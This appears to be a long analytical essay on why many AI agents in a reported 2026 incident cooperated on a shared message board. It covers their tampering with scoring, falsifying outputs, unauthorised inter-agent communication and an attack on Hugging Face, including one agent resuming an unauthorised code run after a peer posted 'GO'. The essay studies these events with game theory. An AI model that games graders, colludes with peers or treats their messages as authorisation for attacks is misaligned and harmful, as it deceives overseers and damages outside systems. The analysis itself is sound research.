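Differences in how varied training is might partly explain why some models become reward-seeking and others don't. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model. Suppose an AI model makes 10,000 training attempts, all on one type of task. A trick that works only on that task can earn reward every time. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 100 types of task, each narrow trick has only 100 chances to earn reward, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all 10,000. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out rare.

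Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same problem. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. The framework held when they tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies, including reward-seeking, that work across many environments.

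Developers train leading models on many kinds of tasks, which makes reward-seeking in the July model more plausible. But neither piece of work examined that model, and the argument from variety also applies to any other strategy that is rewarded across many tasks. Sharing information with other agents could be one, if enough of the training tasks involved teams.

### Sacrifice with little to lose

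The self-risking experiments seem to be a problem for this view, because an agent that wants to pass should not risk failing for the benefit of others. A defender can reply that many of the volunteers did not expect to pass anyway, so they had little to lose. An agent that puts its chance of passing at 1% can lose at most one percentage point by running an experiment, while an agent that puts its chance at 60% and expects the experiment to cut it to 10% would lose 50.

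The clearest example is an agent called EARLY[big], which was poisoned but still had a very large budget. Other agents recruited it for an ambitious trip-wire experiment that required it to end its run early. At first it treated ending early as a real loss, writing that "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" "Oracle" seems to have meant the information the experiment would produce. The others told it to go ahead, and it agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues could not determine how the experiment turned out.

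Agent 49903, which first proposed the trip-wires and later deleted its own, had better prospects and made the opposite choice. Its trip-wire was riskier than most because it also seems to have been meant to test a way of tampering with the scoring. The agent was already more than 90% confident in the evidence for the flag it had worked out. It estimated that the tampering would help in less than 5% of cases, and that the risk of spoiling its submission was "maybe >20%".

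These two choices fit the idea that agents made sacrifices when they had little to lose. Agent 49903 compared a small possible gain with a larger possible loss, and the published part of its reasoning doesn't mention what other agents might learn. This doesn't show that 49903 was indifferent to its peers, because an agent that cared about them a little might also refuse to take a 20% risk of failure for them. The two agents' chances also weren't the only difference between them, since others were pressing EARLY[big] to make the sacrifice.

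Recruiters on the board used the same argument. One told KAM1196A, a reluctant volunteer, that because it was poisoned, it would lose no "scoring value", while the information "saves hundreds". KAM1196A didn't want to throw away its remaining budget, but reasoned that being poisoned made its own run less valuable and that the information would be valuable to many others. It appears to have decided to go ahead.

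### Why low cost is not enough

An agent that cares only about its own score and is certain to fail has no reason to prefer one action over another, because its score will be the same whether it helps the board, sits idle or deletes its notes. Having little to lose removes a reason not to help, but it doesn't explain why the agent would help.

EARLY[big] called its sacrifice "rational", but its near-zero utility doesn't show that. If only its score mattered, doing nothing would have been just as rational. The argument works only if the benefit to the team also mattered. EARLY[big] probably had something to lose, too. With so much budget left, it could have waited to see whether the board found a way to erase the evidence that had poisoned it. A strict score-seeker should have preferred even a small chance of that to ending its run.

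Agents with better prospects raise a different problem, because each would have benefited from a general cheat but would have done best by letting others run the dangerous experiments. With about 1,200 agents on the board, volunteering would usually have added little to an agent's own chance of passing. A shared goal therefore doesn't explain why a particular agent would take the risk, although it does explain why every agent wanted the research done.

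One defence of this explanation is that a volunteer might have hoped the board's discoveries would still save its own run. That could explain tests of falsified records, after which the agent expected to keep running, but it can't explain trip-wires, which were programs that reported only after the agent had submitted. One agent that planned to leave a trip-wire behind recognised this, writing "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add."

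The agents may also have acted out of habit. If training had often rewarded them for investigating how a scorer worked, they might have kept doing so when it could no longer help them. This is plausible, but it would mean the agents were no longer pursuing a score when they made the sacrifice, even though past rewards had produced the behaviour. Habit also explains why they continued the research better than why they made the effort to send the results to others.

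A reward-seeking agent might also have believed that some grader would reward it for helping. In one excerpt, which Wijk and colleagues paraphrased, an agent wondered whether another agent's success would somehow improve its own score, but then reasoned that helping would be altruistic and that it had budget to spare. If defenders of the score explanation count any approval an agent might hope for as a "score", their explanation will fit almost any helpful act. They would need evidence that the agent expected such a reward and would have stopped helping without it.

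GSTX[big]'s warning to another agent, DUPB, is hard to explain for a similar reason. DUPB asked whether the new method for falsifying outputs could fake a flag capture. GSTX[big] replied that it could, but advised DUPB not to try it yet. DUPB was not poisoned, and a failed attempt might expose it to the flag and ruin its chance of passing. If GSTX[big] cared only about its own score, it had no reason to protect DUPB's chance unless it expected DUPB to be useful later.

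## The view that the agents were trading help for help

GSTX[big] did have a use for DUPB. The message that warned DUPB not to try the new method also asked it to look into a further step and report back. DUPB had begun by listing what it could offer: it was not poisoned, and its target program was still running. So GSTX[big] may have been looking after a partner whose help it wanted.

The commenter who attributed the July cooperation to trading favours thought that each agent was still trying to get its own pass, and helped others because they might then help it. The commenter argued that training mostly rewards individual success, since even an agent in a team works towards its own goal from the orchestrator.

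An agent that trades favours benefits only if another agent later chooses to help it because of what it did earlier. This differs from pooling research, where an agent benefits from the others' work regardless of what they think of that agent.

### When returning favours pays

Biologists have studied this kind of exchange for decades because it is hard to explain how it survives. Suppose a helper gives up something to provide someone else with a larger benefit. In a mixed group, those who never help do best, because they receive benefits and give up nothing. Yet a group of only helpers does better than a group with none.

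In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, Trivers (1971) presented a model in which natural selection can work against cheats, who accept help and do not return it. He applied the model to birds' warning cries, cleaning symbioses (in which one animal removes parasites from another) and humans.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes direct reciprocity as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose in every round whether to help the other. Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments between strategies for this game, and the simplest strategy, tit-for-tat, won. It helps in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton applied this analysis to biology in a 1981 paper.

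Let c be the cost of helping, b the benefit to the partner, and d the probability, after each round, that the same two players meet again. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − d). Two tit-for-tat players help each other every time, so each earns (b − c)/(1 − d) on average. A player that never helps gets b from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing after that. Helping is the better policy when

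(b − c)/(1 − d) > b

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and cancelling b leaves

d × b > c

The left side is the value of a returned favour multiplied by the chance that there will be an occasion to return it. If b = 3 and c = 1, then d must be greater than one third:

| Chance of meeting again (d) | Average number of rounds | Earned by each of two tit-for-tat players | Earned by a player that never helps, against tit-for-tat |
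|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 3 |

This is the condition for tit-for-tat to persist once most players use it. Nowak notes that the conditions are slightly stricter for it to also have the advantage in a more evenly mixed group.

Under indirect reciprocity, cooperation can last only if q × b > c, where q is the probability of knowing someone's reputation. With the same numbers, q must also be greater than one third. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to an economy with money, where reputation is the money.

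Nowak's rules concern natural selection, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent deciding whether a favour is worth doing, if b and c are measured as changes in the chance of passing.

### The last round

An agent that is about to exit will not meet anyone again, so d = 0. If it does a favour worth 3 to its partner, the agent loses 1 and has an expected return of 0 × 3 = 0. A good reputation does not help either, because the agent will not be running when others want to reward it.

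The problem can also spread to earlier rounds. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a selfish reason to help in it. Helping in the round before therefore can't earn a favour in return, so neither has a selfish reason to help then either, and so on back to the start. This doesn't happen if the players don't know which round is the last, because there is always some chance of another.

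The agents on the message board had some idea of when they would stop. They often mentioned their remaining budgets in messages, so others could tell who would be leaving soon. But crashes could end a run without warning. An agent that helped only to get help in return should therefore have kept helping while it expected to keep running for a while, helped less as its budget ran out, and preferred partners with plenty of budget left.

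### Conditions for exchange on the board

Partners can reciprocate only if they can recognise each other. Agents on the board picked handles, often based on their tasks. Wijk and colleagues traced messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that each handle usually belonged to a single agent, which they had at first doubted. They counted almost 25,000 messages directed at particular agents and think the true number is considerably higher.

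Some pairs of agents had good reason to expect further contact. On 10 July an agent called 23619E found the main list too crowded, so it created an inbox and asked others to leave replies there. Another agent, 23619B, which seems to have had the same task, used that inbox and later set up its own. The two left messages for each other.

The odds were much worse for two strangers. The board held about 58 messages and files per agent. If an agent had sent 58 messages to partners chosen at random, it would have had about a 5% chance of reaching any particular agent. At that value of d, a favour is worth doing only if the partner gains more than 20 times what the giver loses. Plenty of favours on the board may have passed that test, since an agent could post a file it already had with little effort, and the file might spare another agent all the work of making it. Favours that put an agent's own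 run at risk were less likely to pass.

Reputation could have filled the gap. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a theoretical paper, explains that a concern for reputation can lead people to help those they will probably never see again. The board was a public record, so an agent could in principle look up what another had contributed. But the top-level listing had reached 14 megabytes by the evening of 9 July, and no agent could easily keep track of everyone. Agents did notice good work, though. One that reproduced the first exploit against Hugging Face called the inventor's discovery "BRILLIANT".

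The agents also made offers. An agent called JANFE78 praised a result that FEBFE78B had posted, offered to help interpret the data, and asked for the recipe and a share of the work. This could be the start of a trade, but it could equally be two colleagues dividing up a job, because JANFE78 did not make its help conditional on getting the recipe.

When PHASEONE[big], the board's main coordinator, first asked the founder for its notes, it offered credit and collaboration in return ("WILL_CREDIT_AND_COLLAB"). The founder's published reasoning does not mention credit, only that the newcomer "can take over research". The founder did benefit from the board's later work, because it was still running when GSTX[big] published its method for falsifying outputs, and it reproduced that method. But nothing suggests that GSTX[big] was returning the founder's help.

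Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades. In the one they describe, two agents had each put a modified target program in the shared package store and worried that it might disappear or change. One asked the other to keep checking its program and restore it if necessary, and offered to do the same in return. The other replied that its "reciprocal" guard was active. They seem to have meant the arrangement to keep working if either agent crashed or exited.

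This is a good example of conditions that suit exchange. Both agents knew exactly what they would get, an automatic check was easy to run, and losing a program could set back either one's work. They could also help each other at the same time, so neither had to wait long to find out whether the other would do its part.

The cryptographic signatures are weaker evidence for this view. They could have stopped an agent from taking credit for another's work or ruining its reputation, but they came after most of the collaboration and the main attack on Hugging Face. They also served mainly to prove who had given an order. One agent planned to use its key only for high-stakes approvals and acknowledgements, which has little to do with keeping track of favours.

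### KAM1196A's promise

KAM1196A, the reluctant volunteer mentioned earlier, had first agreed to one of the self-risking experiments, in which it would try to take down its own target program. It reasoned then, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Later it tried to delay the experiment by two hours.

A recruiter, ARVO36861B, then told KAM1196A to go ahead as it had committed to do. The recruiter argued that KAM1196A had little to lose and ended with "please honor commit". While it waited, KAM1196A did what it called an "emotional check" in its reasoning. Its gut feeling was not to waste the remaining budget, but it reasoned, "Yet continuity and fairness says go", and concluded, "We'll honor."

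This is probably the best evidence that ideas about mutual obligation affected a decision that involved a sacrifice. The agent had made a promise, another agent held it to that promise, and it treated keeping it as a matter of fairness. People who trade favours over long periods rely heavily on promises like this.

But it is hard to see what KAM1196A would get in return. ARVO36861B offered it nothing and did not threaten to withhold future help. KAM1196A called the step irreversible and expected to lose its remaining budget, so it could hardly have been protecting its reputation for later use. The excerpt contains no mention of earlier help from the others that KAM1196A might have felt it had to repay. "Fairness" could just as well mean keeping promises in general, or taking one's turn at a dangerous job.

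KAM1196A had more than one motive. It wrote about obeying the collective when it made the promise, and about the total benefit to everyone when it decided to keep it. Any of these motives might have been enough on its own, and the record does not show what the agent would have done without the promise.

The facts are also somewhat uncertain. Wijk and colleagues pieced the recruiter's message together from two parts and are not sure they got it right. They did not confirm that KAM1196A carried out the experiment. On 11 July, KAM1196A developed its own way of swapping one command for another, which it thought might let it pass. If it already had that method when the recruiter wrote, it had more to lose than the recruiter claimed.

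### Help without a return

The agents could have been reciprocating even though explicit trades were rare. Friends rarely state terms when they do each other favours, and an agent could expect a return without asking for one. But that expectation should sometimes appear in its reasoning.

One paraphrased excerpt comes close to showing an agent trading help for help. The agent considered looking into the history of some related bugs to help another agent. It noted that this would not directly help with its own task but might free others to find a generally useful approach. The agent hoped to gain from the group's progress, and did not suggest that anyone would owe it a favour. A general cheat posted on the board would have been just as useful to an agent that had never helped anyone.

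Reciprocity works because those who refuse to help lose something. Wijk and colleagues describe no case in which an agent was refused help because it had given none. New arrivals got advice and tools before contributing anything, but this is only weak evidence against trade, because tit-for-tat also starts by helping, and cooperators in Nowak's model of indirect reciprocity help anyone not known to be a cheat. Distinguishing trade from simple generosity would require knowing how the agents treated one that kept taking help and never gave any.

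The agents may have had few chances to show this, because free-riding seems to have been rare. A defender of the trading view could say that free-riding is rare when reciprocity works. But agents interested only in their own returns should have been tempted to free-ride, especially near the end of their runs. If nothing punished free-riding, either some of them were doing it unnoticed or they were not weighing up the returns.

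The agents also kept cooperating in situations where tit-for-tat would have stopped. In one paraphrased excerpt, an agent noticed that many others were ignoring a request to hold off using a shared queue, but decided it could still follow the request. In another case, an agent responsible for a modified target program fell silent after the program disappeared from the package store. A teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection, and put its own copy in place. When the first agent came back, it thanked the teammate and resumed its role.

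The theory allows for such patience. Under tit-for-tat, a single accidental refusal can start a long series of retaliations, and on the board a crash could easily look like a refusal. Nowak describes a more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, which helps after a refusal with probability 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is two times out of three. So a couple of forgiving agents are no reason to reject reciprocity, but its main distinguishing feature, withdrawing help from those who don't return it, is missing from the published evidence.

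The last-round problem is harder to answer. Nobody could repay an agent for the trip-wire it left behind. In one paraphrased excerpt, an agent setting one up noted that it would not see the evidence after it exited, and described the act as altruistic. Recruiters also looked for agents with little budget left, which had the least to gain from future favours. If agents on the board had been trading help for help, these should have been the hardest to recruit.

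### A habit of returning favours

One reply is that the agents could have learned to act like good trading partners and kept doing so without expecting a return, even when they could no longer gain from the trade. Trivers explains several human feelings, including gratitude, sympathy, trust and aspects of guilt, as adaptations that regulate the exchange of favours. Someone who feels grateful may return a favour without calculating what they will get for it. This tendency is useful in a long relationship and may persist when the relationship is about to end.

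Language models learn from human writing, much of it about promises, debts, credit and fairness. A model could pick up the behaviour that goes with these ideas without needing rewards of its own. KAM1196A's appeal to fairness fits this explanation, as does a paraphrased excerpt in which an agent reasoned that it might be unfair to keep a vulnerability to itself when so many others had tasks and deadlines. Neither agent mentioned getting anything in return.

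A habit need not be tied to a particular partner, either. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalized reciprocity decision rules* studies mothers that nurse other mothers' calves, and distinguishes helping someone who previously helped you from helping anyone once someone has helped you. The second rule, called generalised reciprocity, fits the board well. An agent arrived and found tools and advice from agents that had often stopped running. It could not repay them, but it could pass something on to the agents that came later. Because the rule depends on help already received and not on future returns, it also works for an agent in its last minutes.

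This revision makes the reciprocity view much more plausible, but it replaces the claim that agents helped because they wanted something back with a claim about where their helpfulness came from. An agent with such a habit may be willing to lose its own pass for others. The revised view is also harder to test against the evidence from July. If the habit works as described, agents that received more help should have given more afterwards, including to strangers, but Wijk and colleagues did not measure this.

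The agents' language does not settle whether they were trading help for help either. A model trained on human writing will use words such as "honor" and "fairness" when it discusses a promise, even if something else determines what it does. Trivers's account of human reciprocity also includes suspicion, dislike and moralistic aggression, which help to limit cheating. If the agents had learned the whole human pattern, they should have resented agents that took help without giving it. The published complaints are about other things, such as agents overwriting one another's work.

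Human writing is also only one possible source of the habit, since OpenAI had trained the main July model to collaborate with other agents.

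## The view that training taught the agents to serve a group

OpenAI's training could have produced the July cooperation in several ways. A reward shared among a team might have taught agents to give up their own results for others. Practice as subagents might have taught them to carry out a peer's assignment as if it came from a user. Agents may also have learned to go along with whatever their peers were already doing. None of these explanations requires an agent to expect a pass or a returned favour.

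### What OpenAI has said about the training

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the company's technical report, says that OpenAI intends agents to work alone in most training and evaluation settings. In a fraction of cases, OpenAI turns on features that let a model delegate work to other agents. It describes small groups in which one model launches a few subagents, gives them parts of its task, and exchanges information with them through an official collaboration tool.

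The July agents were working on different tasks and were not supposed to communicate. When OpenAI searched old chains of thought, it found rare cases of agents also collaborating during training without the tool. An agent would write a note into shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent would find the note, infer that it was not alone, and use the same place to make contact. OpenAI gives an invented but typical example in which an agent writes a message into a web address, stating the answer to question 12 and asking for the answer to question 19.

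OpenAI believes this behaviour began when the model generalised from training with the collaboration tool, where working with others is useful. It found that training then reinforced the behaviour. In one run that contributed to the main July model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI was also training the model while the earlier message board existed, so the model may have had direct practice at using one.

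This is good evidence that the model learned during training to find and contact other agents, but it doesn't explain why agents would give up their own chances for each other. OpenAI doesn't say, when it discusses the training, how it divides reward among agents that work together. Improvised channels could spread without any shared reward. In OpenAI's example, an agent that receives the answer to question 19 scores higher on its own test. Training strengthens the steps in a successful attempt, and one of those steps was giving away the answer to question 12. An agent could therefore learn to give help as a by-product of learning to ask for it.

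### How a shared reward can favour sacrifice

After the incident, commentators outside OpenAI guessed that the company had trained groups of agents that could communicate but submitted their own answers, and had rewarded every agent according to its group's total score. Agents trained this way would learn that hard tasks are easier when they work together, which would also explain why some were so excited to find the message board.

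Suppose five agents are each trying to pass a test, and one of them has a 10% chance of passing if it keeps working alone. If it gives up that chance to run an experiment that helps the others, each of the other four becomes 5 percentage points more likely to pass. The helper loses 0.10 expected passes, and the others gain 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 in total.

If training rewards each agent only for its own result, the sacrifice lowers the helper's average reward by 0.10, so training will tend to make the sacrifice rarer. If each agent is instead rewarded for the number of passes in the whole team, the sacrifice raises the helper's average reward by 0.10 (−0.10 + 0.20), so training will tend to make it more common.

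A developer can also mix the two. OpenAI did this years ago with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 with a team of five heroes. A setting called "team spirit", between 0 and 1, controlled how much each hero's reward depended on the team's average instead of its own results. Let t be that weight. In the example, the sacrifice changes the helper's own score by −0.10 and the team average by (−0.10 + 0.20)/5 = +0.02, so the helper's reward changes by

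(1 − t) × (−0.10) + t × 0.02 = −0.10 + 0.12t

This is positive only if t is greater than 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83.

| Weight on the team average (t) | Change in the helper's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 |
| 0.83 | About 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.008 |
| 1 | +0.02 |

So a reward that counts the team and the individual equally would still discourage this sacrifice. The threshold falls quickly when the helper has less to lose. If its own chance is 1% instead of 10%, t only has to exceed about 0.21, and if it has no chance at all, any positive weight on the team is enough. This fills a gap in the score-seeking explanation, which accounted for why a poisoned agent had little reason to refuse an experiment but not for why it would agree to one. Even a small team component in past rewards could have made it tend to agree.

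### The analogy with kin selection

The commentators' hypothesis is modelled on kin selection, in which natural selection can favour sacrifice for relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Suppose an animal has a gene that disposes it to die for its relatives, and its death saves four of them, each with a 50% chance of carrying the gene. One copy of the gene is lost and two are saved on average, so the gene can spread. The general condition is Hamilton's rule, r × b > c, where c is what the helper loses, b is what the relatives gain in total, and r measures how closely they are related to the helper.

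In training, r corresponds to how much a peer's pass adds to the helper's reward, compared with the helper's own pass. Copies of one model have identical weights, but that does not make r equal to 1, because an individual reward would still discourage identical agents from making the sacrifice in the example. When t is 0.83 in a team of five, a peer's pass counts half as much as the helper's own. Hamilton's rule then gives 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, which equals what the helper gives up, so the threshold is at t = 0.83.

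The analogy also explains how the behaviour could appear in a test that scored each agent separately. An agent could carry over a habit that a shared reward strengthened earlier without believing that it shares a score with anyone, just as an animal helps its relatives without calculating how many genes they share.

### Whether OpenAI used a group reward

The evidence that OpenAI trained the July model this way is circumstantial. OpenAI gave team rewards to OpenAI Five, to agents playing hide-and-seek, and to agents that developed their own simple language. It therefore knew the method, but none of these projects involved large language models. The commentators also noted that Anthropic's agents cooperated less smoothly in Anthropic's own experiments, but the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

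According to Anderson, public information shows only subagent training. That is not enough for this hypothesis, because a subagent normally reports to its orchestrator instead of submitting its own answer, so it has no separate score to sacrifice. Subagent training could make agents treat their own runs as expendable, but it would not give them practice at choosing between their own pass and another agent's.

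A group reward might also fail to teach agents to help. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a small grid world in which two agents each have a locked door and must share one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1.0 if both doors open. To get the shared reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. It loses nothing by doing so, but the other agent can't tell that anyone dropped the key for it.

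Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning algorithms, several of them designed for teams. With all nine, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not solve the problem. When Malenfant and Richards also gave the agents a record of their own last action, one of the simplest algorithms began to succeed, although its results varied a lot between runs. The team algorithms they tested still failed.

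Credit assignment, or working out which actions led to a reward, is difficult here because a team reward goes to every agent, including those that contributed nothing. In the five-agent example, suppose each agent starts with an independent 10% chance of passing. The sacrifice raises the expected number of passes from 0.5 to 0.6, but the actual number typically varies by about 0.7 from one attempt to the next. By the usual statistical standard, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 750 attempts with the sacrifice and 750 without it.

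Unlike the agents in the grid world, language models can see what they did earlier, reason about who might benefit, and tell each other when something helped, so a group reward could work much better for them. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that sharing a reward automatically produces helpful agents, even when helping has no downside for the helper.

How a developer divides the reward among agents also matters. Anderson expects that if training rewards each agent for its apparent contribution, agents will have an incentive to exaggerate their work, free-ride, and hide their methods so that others can't take credit for them. The July agents mostly did the opposite, publishing working code with instructions. This behaviour fits training that rewarded the team's combined result better than training that rewarded individual contributions, but it also fits training with no group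 reward.

### Taking a peer's message as an instruction

Subagent training could explain some sacrifices without the kind of group reward the commentators proposed. The orchestrator decides what needs doing, and a subagent can be useful without understanding how its part fits into the whole. If the subagent's reward depends on the orchestrator's success, training may simply strengthen its habit of carrying out assignments. Some, but not all, published training methods reward subagents this way.

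Ants coordinate in a similar way. They follow chemical trails left by other ants without having to know what the colony needs, and parasites can exploit this by imitating the signals. An agent with a comparable habit might follow an instruction in a message to wreck its own test, without considering whether this would help anyone.

In July, users instructed agents to exploit one program through one vulnerability. Messages on the board contained many other requests and assignments, which Wijk and colleagues note the agents may have taken as instructions. One OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration could explain this. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent was preparing to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute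 deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", and continued.

Nothing about the systems had changed, and the second agent had no more right to approve the attack than the first. However, the first agent already wanted to run the code, so it may have used the message as an excuse. That explanation fits less well with a paraphrased excerpt from Wijk and colleagues, in which an agent that had gained access to a cloud service checked whether the board had posted any HOLDs. It found none and concluded that it was free to see what its new credentials could reach. The agent treated the board as deciding what it was allowed to do.

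The same training might explain why some agents gave orders. A model that practises as both orchestrator and subagent learns to delegate as well as to follow orders. PHASEONE[big], the board's main coordinator, reasoned early on that it should find a way to delegate instead of taking responsibility for everything itself.

Anderson reports that OpenAI blames subagent training for this deference, but OpenAI itself says only that the training led agents to communicate through unofficial channels. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as a separate problem, and is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. The link between subagent training and deference is plausible, but OpenAI has not published evidence for it.

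Requests from other agents clearly mattered in some of the experiments where agents put themselves at risk. In one, an agent was deciding whether to take down its own target program. Another agent gave permission on the condition that it accept "permadeath", meaning its task would be lost for good. The first agent believed it was already poisoned and could see no way to fix that. It noted that it had an explicit yes, wrote "Need decide" and "Team asks test", and went ahead. It was responding to a request, but it also considered its own prospects and treated the decision as its own.

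The history of the trip-wires is also mixed evidence. After agent 49903 proposed them on 9 July, several agents near the end of their budgets quickly set up their own. PHASEONE[big] had not yet made the project a priority, so obedience can't explain these first trip-wires. But interest then largely died out until PHASEONE[big] appointed agents to lead the work and recruit volunteers. The agents may not have needed assignments to start the experiments, but assignments may have been important for keeping them going.

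Agents also disobeyed, so if they had a habit of deference, other motives sometimes overrode it. KAM1196A tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, and 49903 deleted its trip-wire. In one message quoted by OpenAI, an agent complained that another was blocking a shared queue and had "ignored our pause requests".

### Joining in because others had

Some agents followed their peers without being told to. The agent that decided to continue the attack cited its impossible task and the fact that its peers were "doing it", not an order. Wijk and colleagues found that newcomers often joined one of the active "lanes" without thinking much about whether it would help their own task. One, on finding the board, wrote, "Maybe we should join reset orchestration lane." In a paraphrased excerpt, another agent decided that it urgently needed to join the current team.

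Agents also looked to past behaviour for guidance, much as people follow custom when nobody is in charge. When the agent responsible for a modified target program went silent, a teammate worked out what a reasonable warning would be before taking over. It recalled that another agent had once waited before making an emergency replacement, and decided to do the same.

Participation in the attack on Hugging Face rose quickly from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read files on the company's servers. This discovery made the attack much more promising, so even an agent that ignored its peers had a good reason to join. The speed with which agents joined is therefore not clear evidence of conformity.

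Copying can also be sensible because seeing many agents use a method is evidence that it works. When one agent copied another's new kind of inbox, it reasoned that a separate directory might be less crowded than the main list. Conformity in the stricter sense means that an agent follows the others even after accounting for all the evidence from their behaviour about what works. The July record contains few cases where this kind of conformity can be told apart from sensible copying.

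Anderson also objects that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the swarm probably contained those most willing to join in. Their peers' example may have given them a justification for something they were inclined to do anyway. Some agents saw the same messages and refused, including one quoted by OpenAI that said "We won't" and called the attack "clearly unethical."

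Conformity explains how the behaviour spread better than how it began, since some agent had to leave the first message and some agent had to run the first dangerous experiment. It also has the weakest connection to what is known about OpenAI's training. A model could learn to conform from shared workspaces in training, but it could equally learn this from human writing, which has many examples of people conforming.

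### Help that could bring no return

The trip-wires are the best examples of help that could not benefit the helper, because they reported only after an agent's run had ended. At least two agents understood this, as one called its trip-wire altruistic and another noted, in a paraphrased excerpt, that its signal would help the board but not itself.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra adds that some agents on the board had tasks that were possible. One of them solved its task legitimately and then told the others that its flag matched the one they had worked out by the shortcut, which confirmed to them that the shortcut produced correct flags. The agent already had an honest answer, so it did not need the shortcut, and it had nothing to gain from the research into hiding poisoned flags.

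A group reward explains well why an agent would help others after securing its own pass, since that is the only way it can still raise the team's total. An agent trained purely on its own score, with some pressure to finish efficiently, should submit and stop. But posting about a flag on the board takes almost no effort, so even a very weak tendency to help would be enough to produce this behaviour. That tendency could come from a small team reward, from subagent training, or from the general helpfulness that developers try to teach their models. These cases are therefore strong evidence against a trade of favours, but much weaker evidence for any particular kind of training.

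A strong group reward, unlike a weak one, would lead agents to help others even when this substantially reduced their own chances of passing. The evidence for such help is less favourable to the hypothesis. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* reports that several volunteers for these experiments ended their runs early, but many volunteers believed they had little chance of passing. 49903, by contrast, expected to pass, and deleted its trip-wire because it put the risk to its submission at perhaps 20% or more. If it had been trying to maximise the total number of passes among 1,200 agents, lowering its own chance of passing by 20 percentage points would have been worthwhile as long as each of the others gained more than about one sixtieth of a point.

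This isn't decisive, because 49903 thought the evidence for the existing flag was already strong, so it may have expected the experiment to teach the others almost nothing. A habit learned in small training teams might also not extend to a crowd of 1,200. Still, 49903's choice fits an agent that gave its own pass much more weight than anyone else's. Its past rewards could have depended to a modest degree on its team's results, but the choice doesn't fit an agent that counted every pass equally.

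The agents' word "altruistic" is accurate as far as the score is concerned if an agent risks its score and can get nothing back. But if OpenAI trained the agent on a group reward, similar acts may have raised its reward many times before, because it would have shared in the benefit. The behaviour remained in the July test, where the reward was no longer shared.

### Cooperation as a product of reward

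On this view, past reward produced the cooperation, so the two are not rival causes of the July events. The agents may have been sincerely trying to help one another. It could be true both that they cared about their peers and that they were doing what training had rewarded.

A group reward also doesn't make agents less likely to cheat. Suppose one of five agents, each with a 10% chance of passing, finds an answer key that guarantees a pass. Using the key raises its own expected score by 0.9. Giving it to the other four adds another 3.6 to the team's total. If the agents are rewarded on that total, sharing the key raises the reward four times as much as using it does, so training would reinforce sharing more strongly. The team would be cooperating fully, but no one could tell from its high reward whether any member could do the task.

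An agent may also help its peers because it thinks a grader will reward the whole group. The agent that wondered whether another's success would improve its own score was asking a question that would have made sense in training with a group reward. If it had answered yes and helped for that reason, it would have been cooperating to get reward.

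## The view that the agents treated copies of themselves as one party

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of one model. This suggests two further explanations, neither of which depends on returned favours or a shared reward in training. According to the copy argument, an agent that cares only about passing should cooperate with a copy of itself, because the copy will probably make the same choice. According to the shared-identity account, the agents did not firmly distinguish themselves from other instances, so helping a peer did not feel like a loss.

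These explanations describe agents with different motives. An agent persuaded by the copy argument is still selfish, so it has no reason to help its peers if its own choice is no evidence of what they will do. An agent with a shared identity would help even a peer that had no choice to make.

### Why a selfish agent might cooperate with its copy

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, use these payoffs for the player choosing the row:

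| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory. But two exact copies facing the same problem will make the same choice, so one can't get 3 points while the other gets 0. They get 2 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect.

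Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) quotes him: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." Hofstadter's players only need to be rational and to realise that the others are too, so they need not be copies.

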